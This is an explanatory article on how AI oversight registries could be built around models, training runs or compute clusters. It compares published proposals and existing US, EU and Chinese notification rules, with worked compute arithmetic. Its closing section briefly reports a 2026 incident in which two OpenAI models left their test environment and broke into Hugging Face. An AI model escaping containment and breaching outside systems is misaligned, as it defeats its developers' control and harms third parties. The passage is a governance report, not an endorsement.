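# Registering AI models, training runs or compute clusters: which unit should oversight use?

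## What can be registered and how to judge the choice

A registry of advanced AI is an official record of facts that developers, or the owners of large computing facilities, must report. The usual argument for one is that outsiders know very little. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public still knew little about how companies build and test most advanced models, particularly those used only inside the company that made them.

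A registry's unit of registration is the thing that gets one entry. Regulators in other fields use very different units. In its survey of existing registries, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) mentions American lists of food facilities, clinical trials and medical devices, which are places, activities and products respectively. AI offers the same three options, with a compute cluster as the place, a training run as the activity and a trained model as the product.

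### From chips to a model in use

Training a model starts with a compute cluster. This is a set of specialised AI chips in a data centre, linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Some developers own their clusters and others rent them from cloud providers, so the owner of the chips is often not the developer training the model. Clusters have grown quickly. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), and in July 2024 xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000.

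The developer uses the cluster to carry out a training run, a continuous job on many chips that sets or changes a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that fix the strength of each connection in a neural network, and together they define the model. The first stage, pre-training, exposes the network to a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. It takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes pre-training as often the stage that needs the most computation.

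In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the base model further on selected examples, or rewards it for answers that people prefer or that software can verify. The developer typically alternates this with testing until the results are good enough, so post-training tends to be a series of smaller jobs rather than one big one like pre-training. Its share of the total used to be around 1%. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that by mid-2025 industry observers were putting it at 10 to 20% and expecting it to rise. A registry that lists only the pre-training run therefore leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable.

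Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The developer can use the model for its own research and software before anyone outside has seen it, which is called internal use. The developer may then release the model, either through an online service, where the weights stay with the developer, or by publishing the weights for download. After release, the developer issues updates, and other companies adapt the weights if they can get them. Engineers can also produce new models through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". One pre-training run can end up behind many products, and a registry of models may group related versions into a model family that shares one entry.

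### Amounts, speeds and thresholds

FLOP measures how many arithmetic operations are performed, and is easily confused with FLOP/s, the rate at which hardware can perform them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s would do the same work in about two seconds.

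Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A cluster's capacity is the number of operations it can perform per second, measured in FLOP/s or in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100 chip.

Chips do not sustain their rated speed in training. They wait for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that a job actually achieves, and for language models Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) combine these quantities in one formula:

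C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the maximum speed of each chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which computation to include in the total.

A threshold is the size above which a model, run or cluster must be registered. It is commonly set in training compute for models and runs, and in computing speed for clusters. Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster threshold is a different kind of rule, because it applies to the mere possession of equipment that can be used for training or inference. They also want training compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, identifying models that deserve a closer look without establishing whether they are dangerous.

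### Registering, notifying and licensing

A notification is a message telling an authority that something has happened or soon will. A registry is a standing list that an authority may build from notifications and that registrants may have to keep current. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Unlike notification and registration, licensing requires an authority to approve an activity before it begins.

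McKernon and colleagues want to keep licensing and mandatory safety standards out of a model registry because they think AI safety tests and good practice are still too immature for governments to enforce with confidence. Their registry would mostly collect information that developers already have.

In practice, a registry can come quite close to a licence. Hadfield and colleagues also propose plain disclosure, filed confidentially with the government and with no other duties necessarily attached. But they would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model and would, at a minimum, remove a model from the registry for a deceptive filing. Together, these rules would let the authority take a model off the market, much as it could by revoking a licence. Registration still differs from licensing at the start, because a developer who files honestly does not have to wait for a decision.

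### One project in three registries

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to that of an H100 in a number format common in training. The cluster's maximum is then 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, pre-training proceeds at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and passes 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. After 90 days it has reached about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. (A US executive order of 2023 set its reporting thresholds at these same round figures, 10^26 FLOP for a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster.)

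By then the job has used 216 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one AI chip allocated for one hour. Ninety days is an ordinary length, since Erben and colleagues report that runs for leading systems usually take two to four months. How soon the run passes 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on utilisation. It would take 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%.

Each of the three registries would hold a different entry for this project, and would receive it at a different time.

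| Unit of registration | When the entry can first appear | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster | When the chips are in place, or earlier if owners must report plans | Owner, location, maximum capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| Training run | When the developer commits the chips to the job, shortly before day 0 | 100,000 chips, 40% expected utilisation, 90 days planned, about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP expected | What the finished model will be able to do |
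| Model | After training, before public release | Developer, size, architecture, data, final training compute, test results, intended functions | What the developer did with the model before filing |

The model entry follows McKernon and colleagues, who propose registration before public deployment. Under that rule, a developer could use the model internally for months without filing anything. The run entry follows what Erben and colleagues recommend including in an advance notice. They estimate that developers become highly confident of these figures between a few days and two weeks before training begins.

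Small changes to the project affect the three registries differently. If the developer gives up on day 40, the run has already used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and has an entry in the registry of runs. The registry of models stays empty because no model is released, and the cluster's entry doesn't change. If the developer instead reserves half the chips for inference, the cluster's entry is again unchanged, but the run now needs 58 days to pass 10^26 FLOP.

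If the developer then finishes training, releases the model, and later distils a smaller one from it, a registry of models would either add an entry for the smaller model or list it under the existing family. A registry of runs would include the distillation only if that job crossed the threshold by itself, which it may well not, since distillation is designed to use little compute.

The party that files can also change. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider registers the cluster and may know only roughly what it is used for. Providers have billing and performance data, and Erben and colleagues think months of access to tens of thousands of tightly linked chips would be decent evidence of a large training run. But the provider would still have to infer what the developer already knows.

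### Four tests

A unit has to be definable, hard to leave off the register, identifiable early enough to be useful, and possible to check afterwards. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a metric on similar grounds, saying it is easy to measure, hard to circumvent, possible to estimate before training, and externally verifiable. But a metric is different from the unit it measures, so two people can agree exactly on how to count operations and still disagree about which operations belong to one run.

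A unit is well defined if a developer and an inspector, working separately, would count the same number of entries. The European Commission concedes that models are hard to delimit because developers work iteratively. It therefore starts a model's life at the beginning of the large pre-training run and treats the result of any later changes by the same provider as the same model. This is workable, but it defines a model by a run, and runs can also be hard to delimit. If a developer updates its weights continuously, no obvious moment separates one run from the next. For clusters, the difficulty is deciding how fast the link between two buildings must be for them to count as one.

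Because of difficulties like these, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead, once their yearly spending on AI research or computation passes some level. Companies are easier to tell apart, but the same problem arises when someone has to decide what each company in a registry must report on.

The second test is how hard it would be to keep a cluster, run or model off the registry when the rules require someone to report it. Physical size makes this harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale development needs hardware on a scale that is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A model, by contrast, is a set of numbers in storage, and a developer can use it internally without releasing it. A run needs the hardware too, but the same chips can also serve customers, so their presence doesn't show that a run is under way. Developers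 can also stay under a threshold by dividing a job, for example among several cloud providers.

Early warning is the time between the entry and the moment when the model could do harm or good. In the 100,000-chip project, the cluster can be registered before training begins, while a model entry filed just before release comes after the 90 days of pre-training, the post-training and any internal use of the weights. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the notice they propose, filed before pre-training, is of limited help in assessing risk because there is no model to assess yet.

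The last test is later checking, which means establishing whether declared entries are true. It is separate from the second test, and an authority may be good at one and poor at the other. Suppose the developer declares the 90-day run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can calculate that this implies a utilisation below 12%, well outside the normal range, and can ask for an explanation. But this calculation would not reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into chips or data-centre equipment that record, prove or limit how they are used, could in principle supply some of the figures without relying on the developer's word.

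A property that helps a unit on one criterion often hurts it on another. A cluster is bulky, so it is hard to hide and an inspector can count its chips, but the inspector learns little from that count about how the chips are being used. A model's entry can include test results, which bear most directly on risk, but those results aren't available until training is done. A training run is closer to the decision to build a powerful model, but it leaves behind only the weights and whatever records the developer or its cloud provider kept.

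A regulator cannot solve these problems by adjusting the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth of the number in the project above. A cluster threshold low enough to include a facility of that size would also include many that never train a leading model.

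## Proposals for registries of models, training runs and clusters

Each of the three units has advocates. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry of models in July 2023, so that governments would know who was building the most advanced systems. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea into a detailed design in 2024. Hadfield (2026) set out the theory behind it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wanted governments to learn of the largest training runs before they begin. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would prohibit large training runs and require registration of every AI cluster above a very small size.

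| Proposal | Who files | What triggers an entry | Who sees it | What follows a failure to register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Developer | Deploying a model at or just above the level of GPT-4 | A secure government office | Nobody may legally deploy or use the model |
| McKernon and colleagues | Developer | Public release of a model that passes any of several thresholds | Government, with a short public list | Fines for the developer and for business users |
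| Hadfield | Developer | Deploying a frontier model in the country | Government | Penalties for commercial buyers who did not check |
| Belfield | Developer, and owners of large data centres | Planning a run larger than any before | Government, later also auditors | The government halts the run and may impose sanctions |
| Scher and colleagues | National governments | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or a planned run above 10^22 FLOP | An international technical body and the states that help it monitor | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, in the last resort, force |

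### Registering models before they reach the market

Hadfield and colleagues wanted to set the threshold just above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to define it by both size and capabilities. Hadfield later explained that the threshold marks the point where governments can no longer see what exists. The group did not claim that danger begins there. The idea that governments need this visibility comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states needed official maps and fixed surnames before they could tax land and people effectively. Modern governments likewise register companies, cars, pesticides and securities, and build more detailed rules on those registries.

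On this account, earlier AI was not much of a problem because systems that scored loan applications or looked for tumours were part of products and businesses that regulators already knew. General-purpose models aren't tied to a particular product or business. Outsiders can't study them as they would a car, by buying one and taking it apart, because companies keep the data and training methods secret and few researchers could afford to repeat the work.

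The main strength of this argument is its modesty, since a government can ask developers what they have built without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Hadfield points out that leading scientists disagree completely about the dangers, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on one side and Yann LeCun on the other. But the argument is not by itself a reason to register models rather than training runs or clusters, since a government can know just as little about those. Hadfield proposes registering models because she treats registration as a condition of taking part in a market, and developers sell access to models.

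McKernon and colleagues replaced the comparison with GPT-4 by numbers. A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or part of a word;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers that the model actually uses as it runs;
- training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field, or if someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier.

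The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cyber-attacks, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself. McKernon and colleagues chose the figures to exclude every model deployed before January 2024.

The alternative conditions matter for models with an unusual ratio of parameters to training data. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 10^11 active parameters and 10^14 tokens of training data would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, but the developer would still have to register it because of the amount of training data. So a developer could not avoid registration simply by building a smaller model and training it for longer.

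The condition for high-risk fields is harder to apply. A developer knows how much computation it used, but whether a model is found to lower the barrier to cyber-attacks depends on who tests it and how, and such tests were still immature. As general models get better at programming, this condition could also cover many that are a thousand times below the main threshold.

An entry would give the basic facts about a model and its training, and describe how the developer protects the weights and watches for problems after release. The figures for compute and parameters would have to be accurate to within 10%, and the token count to within 5%. Developers would have to share the results of any safety tests they had run, but would not have to run any. Hadfield also wants to know where the training data came from. McKernon and colleagues would not ask for this at first, because companies guard their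 sources closely and some fear lawsuits.

McKernon and colleagues were also wary of collecting information about hardware. A leaked list of sites could help saboteurs and spies, and governments do suffer leaks. In 2015 attackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management and compromised 22.1 million records. Under the proposal, developers would report the combined speed of the clusters they used and name any cloud provider, but would not give locations or a detailed inventory. A regulator would learn that a large cluster exists, but not where to send an inspector.

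The rest of the entry would be largely confidential too. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of models in a public database. They thought governments could learn what they needed without exposing trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would publish a searchable list of registered models, each with a unique identifier. They want civil servants to run the registry, partly so that governments build their own expertise. They warn against delegating the work, citing the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft.

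### Making buyers check

A public list is necessary because all three model proposals rely on customers for enforcement. The 2023 ban on using unregistered models applied even to private individuals, while the later versions concentrate on businesses. McKernon and colleagues say that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would be a poor use of public money, and Hadfield refers to commercial purchasers.

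The duty resembles those of American employers, who must check that new workers may legally work in the country, and banks, which must verify their customers' identities. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products would be fined, so it would ask the developer for proof of registration, and a developer without proof would lose the sale. McKernon and colleagues regard this as the main incentive to register. They would also fine developers directly, either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed sum for each day of delay. The buyers' duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give them time to learn the rules.

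This would save the government a good deal of inspection, and it would reach foreign developers, who would have to register to sell. But a customer who finds no entry for a model can't tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model is below the threshold, because customers can't measure training compute. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to promise their large clients that a model is registered or that it does not qualify. A promise that a model doesn't qualify would often rest on figures that only the developer has.

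Hadfield argues that the buyer's duty would also give governments an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had never tested for, officials could suspend the registration of a model they now thought too risky, and every business customer would have to stop using it. Software might check a model's status automatically, perhaps each time a customer sends the model a request. Officials could suspend a model for risk alone, even if its developer had obeyed every rule, whereas in the 2023 proposal removal from the registry was a penalty for bad filing.

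But suspension mainly stops sales. A developer could keep using the model inside the company, where no buyer has to check anything. Suspension would also do little about weights already downloaded. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it downloads for its own use, and adds that open-weight models are too small to count as frontier models because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. That is out of date when size is measured by training compute, since Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in 2024, while Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25.

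### Notice before a training run

Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then it may have caused serious harm or been stolen. Belfield therefore wants developers to notify the government before any training run above a compute threshold, since they can estimate training compute in advance.

The notice could be short at first. Belfield imagines one government AI safety institute telling another that a company intends to begin training on 1 September. Developers would separately describe how they protect the training process and the weights, and share the results of safety tests. As models became more capable, the notice could grow into a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually the notice might become a licence, with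 regulators having to approve each run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off-switches among the things governments could later build on it. Belfield is more open about where notification might lead. This helps governments plan for the long term, but it may make companies more reluctant to accept notification.

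Few companies would have to file a notice. Belfield is concerned with training runs larger than any before, which in 2024 meant about 10^26 FLOP, and expects only a few companies to be capable of one, once or twice a year. The threshold would rise over time, which would keep the paperwork down. But a run that needs a notice one year might not need one two years later, even though better algorithms would by then get more out of the same amount of compute.

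The owners of large data centres would report too, and American owners would also report large jobs they run for foreign customers. Officials could compare these reports with the developers' notices. If a data centre's chips are busy for three months on what looks like a single job, and no developer has filed a notice, an official could ask why. Belfield proposes that the government halt runs that break the rules, including the rule on notice. The laboratory and the data centre might both face sanctions, depending on how far each was to blame.

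A training run has no customers, so the buyer's duty has no direct equivalent here. Belfield proposes using the supply of chips instead. Governments could let a company build up a large stock of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight of its training runs. Internationally, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow only countries with a certified system of regulation to import advanced chips. An international agency would monitor individual companies and facilities. In a rival design, based partly on civil aviation, the agency would certify whole countries instead.

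Control over chips works best against a company that still needs more of them. A company that already has a sufficient cluster could ignore the threat of being denied more, though probably not for long, because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues.

The proposal assumes that leading models will continue to need enormous clusters. Belfield thought a run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which is more than almost any company in the world could manage. Belfield conceded that the case would be much weaker if progress came from better algorithms or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. The proposal also depended on American reporting rules that the Trump administration repealed in January 2025.

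### Why a treaty would count clusters of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Before a permitted run above 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned would have to submit the code, the data and the expected training compute, and the developer would have to wait for approval, as under a licence.

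The cluster register is meant to enforce these limits. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would give an international technical body a list of every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, and update it at least every 90 days. The list would include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owner has networked them to work together. H100s often come in servers of eight, so a cluster of two such servers would not have to be listed, but three in one building would.

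This threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the 10^20 FLOP/s in the American order of 2023. It is this low because of the limit on training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the American threshold could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, while a thousand H100s would need 29 days and sixteen would need five years.

Someone who wanted to break the limit with unregistered chips would therefore have to wait for years or secretly combine many small sites. Finishing within 90 days would take about 325 H100s, spread across at least 21 sites. The treaty would forbid splitting a cluster this way, and the low threshold would also make it difficult. Scher and colleagues did not want to set the threshold much lower, because ordinary people might then break the rules. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford, and connections outside data centres are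 slower than 25 gigabits per second.

The margin is thinner for the treaty's other limits. The same 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of existing models, in about six months. They could reach 10^22 FLOP, above which governments must report a run, in 18 days. (Scher and colleagues say around one week, which is right if the chips sustain their full 16-bit speed.)

Sixteen chips can't produce anything like a leading model, since they would need more than 1,500 years to repeat the 90-day run of the 100,000-chip project described earlier. If the treaty prohibited training only above 10^26 FLOP, a cluster threshold of 1,600 H100-equivalents would give the same five years of protection and would spare laboratories with just a few servers. So the 16-chip threshold is only as well founded as the treaty's 10^24 FLOP training limit. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody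 knows how much training compute is dangerous, but they prefer a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic.

Scher and colleagues also expect any fixed limit to become less safe. They use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cluster threshold would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years, and would soon afterwards have to cover home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and do not think they should. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately for up to thirty days without further approval, but that would only postpone the problem. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Someone who supports the cluster register for this purpose but rejects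 limits on research would need another way to deal with falling thresholds.

MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The register would therefore include many universities and small companies that will never train a leading model, along with every supercomputer, whatever scientists use it for. Their other duties would be heavier than supplying a list every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands but under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. Nobody could transfer chips without approval and 14 days' notice, and even a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. A plain register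 with the same threshold would burden owners far less, but it would leave the treaty's members with little means of enforcing the ban on training.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its aims, and the penalties reflect that. A government accused of a violation would have five days to reply. If the treaty's council confirmed the violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. In extreme cases, other members could carry out cyber or military attacks on a facility. With penalties this severe, an honest mistake in a list of small clusters could become a serious diplomatic problem.

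### How the purpose decides the unit

Perhaps the most important difference between these proposals is how much one missing entry would matter. If a developer leaves a model off a market registry, officials can fine it and businesses may avoid it, and the other entries are still useful. If a developer starts a leading run without notice, a warning system has failed for that run, although a report from the data centre might reveal it in time. A treaty of the kind that Scher and colleagues propose cannot tolerate a single large gap, because they believe that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. Nobody planning a forbidden run would register it, so the treaty's members would have to account for all the hardware that could carry out such a run, whatever its owners said they were using it for.

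Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Even a complete registry of finished models would come too late for this purpose. A list of clusters, however, would be nearly useless for Hadfield's purpose. An official who is worried that AI companions may manipulate children needs to know what the models do and which companies are responsible for them, and chip counts don't show either.

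The proposals also assume different amounts of trust. McKernon and colleagues ask companies to share information with their own government, and they keep the demands small so that companies will cooperate. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so they put the location of each cluster among the first items on their list. McKernon and colleagues leave locations out for security.

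Hadfield's paper also proposes a separate registry for AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks, such as signing contracts, with little supervision. The registry is meant to help people who suffer a loss through an agent's actions find someone to sue, or sue the agent itself if the law comes to allow that. It would list individual agents, many of which may run on the same model. The record would have to be public so that the other party to a contract could consult it, whereas Hadfield would keep disclosures about models confidential.

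The more detailed proposals combine units. Belfield's covers data centres as well as training runs, and the one by Scher and colleagues covers training runs as well as clusters. MIRI also suggests that the United States and China could first track AI hardware at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate mutually verifiable limits on training.

A registry designed for one of these purposes would be hard to adapt to another. A government using McKernon and colleagues' registry would know the combined speed of the clusters behind each registered model, and perhaps the name of a cloud provider. If it then joined the treaty, it would have 120 days to find every other cluster in the country larger than two servers.

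## Notification rules that have been tried

Several governments have made companies report some of these facts. The United States required reports on both models and clusters for a little over a year, the European Union has kept a record of advanced models since August 2025, and China lists AI services offered to its public. The EU also has a database of data centres, but built it to track energy use.

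| Rule | What companies report | Threshold | When the report is due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models and their training; clusters | 10^26 FLOP for a model, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | On an ongoing basis | Not in force since January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department draft (2024) | Training runs; clusters | The same figures | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Never took effect |
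| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Models | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will pass it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Models, safety plans, incidents | 10^26 FLOP | On release, with regular summaries about internal use | In force |
| China's filing rules | Algorithms and services | Potential to influence public opinion | Around launch | In force |
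| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Every year | In force |

### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two sets of reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were developing large models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

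The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. The cluster duty applied to machines in one data centre with fast links between them, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s. These figures were provisional and Commerce could change them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first "living example" of a compute threshold. Commerce later acknowledged that the threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

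A cloud provider's report on a cluster did not have to name the developers renting its chips. To close this gap for foreign customers, the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to identify any foreign customer that used their chips for a large training run. Providers would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. For American developers on rented chips, officials would have had to match the two lists themselves.

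### A quarterly report that never started

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The answers are the only filings under the order that Commerce has described. In its later account, Commerce doesn't say how many companies replied. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the survey, forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence.

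Commerce then published a draft of a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would email the department if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s, or planning to do either within six months. The department would reply with questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Commerce planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

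The draft changed the unit slightly. The order's threshold applied to a model and all the computation used to train it, while the draft's applied to a training run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training, the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the order's threshold. Under the draft, the developer could argue that these were two runs, each too small to report. The draft defined training broadly enough to include post-training but did not specify when two jobs count as one run.

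Officials could also get less warning than "six months' notice" suggests. A company that planned far ahead would have reported a run two or even three times before it began. But if a company decided on 16 April that the 90-day run described earlier would start on 1 May, it would not have had to report the run until 15 July, in the eleventh week of training. Even if officials sent their questions the same day, the answers could arrive two weeks after pre-training had finished. A duty to report within a few days of the decision would have told officials about this run before it started. Commerce chose quarterly dates to make reporting predictable for companies, and it asked for comments on the frequency.

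The draft rule sensibly required a company that had filed once to keep reporting every quarter, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report, until it had given that confirmation seven times in a row. A missed report from a known developer would then have given the regulator a reason to contact it. The requirement would not have covered companies that had never filed.

Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is strange because the department had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. It may have avoided a precise number to keep particular companies' answers confidential. Officials may also still not have known whether anyone had built a cluster of this size. Either way, the system would have been small. Commerce estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

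Comments on the draft reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still a draft in mid-November, according to the copy listed in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and the quarterly reports never began.

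The one attempt to register training runs and AI clusters together offers almost no evidence about whether companies would have complied, but it does show that a registry based on an executive order is fragile. The government had considerable legal power, since the Defense Production Act lets it ask questions, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Act remained in force after the order ended, and another president could presumably use it again.

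### The EU's record of advanced models

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it.

The EU's entry is for a model, but the rule can in effect require advance notice of a training run, because the duty to file can arise before the model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks from when the model passes the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The 100,000-chip project would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, so for a run of that size the deadline depends on when the developer knew it would pass.

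A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, despite the amount of computation used to train it. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model it was not notified about, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, but this depends on someone noticing the model.

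Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The number of notifications it has received is harder to establish. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the first year, from August 2025, without giving a number. During that year, companies had to comply but the Commission could not yet punish them. Its AI Office received information from providers and discussed their safety practices with them, and most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

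Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The AI Office must therefore have some working list of these companies, whatever it has published.

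No enforcement reported so far concerns a missing notification. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered protection against theft of the weights, access for outside evaluators, and how companies watch for misuse after release. The Commission did not write to every leading developer because it was already in close contact with some.

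A second set of requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had found earlier that many developers gave only sketchy information about their data, or none. This is the closest thing to a compliance record under the Act, and it isn't encouraging. The duty to publish a summary covers many more models than Article 52 does, so the record offers little direct evidence about notifications by the few largest developers. But it suggests that companies may not take a filing duty seriously while nobody can fine them, even when the authority knows who they are.

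The Commission also has few people to check the notifications it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small might manage a short list of models, but it would struggle to verify the figures in each notification while also evaluating the models and investigating incidents.

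### Models that never reach the market

An incident in July 2026 exposed a more basic weakness in the European rule. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported. (Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act.)

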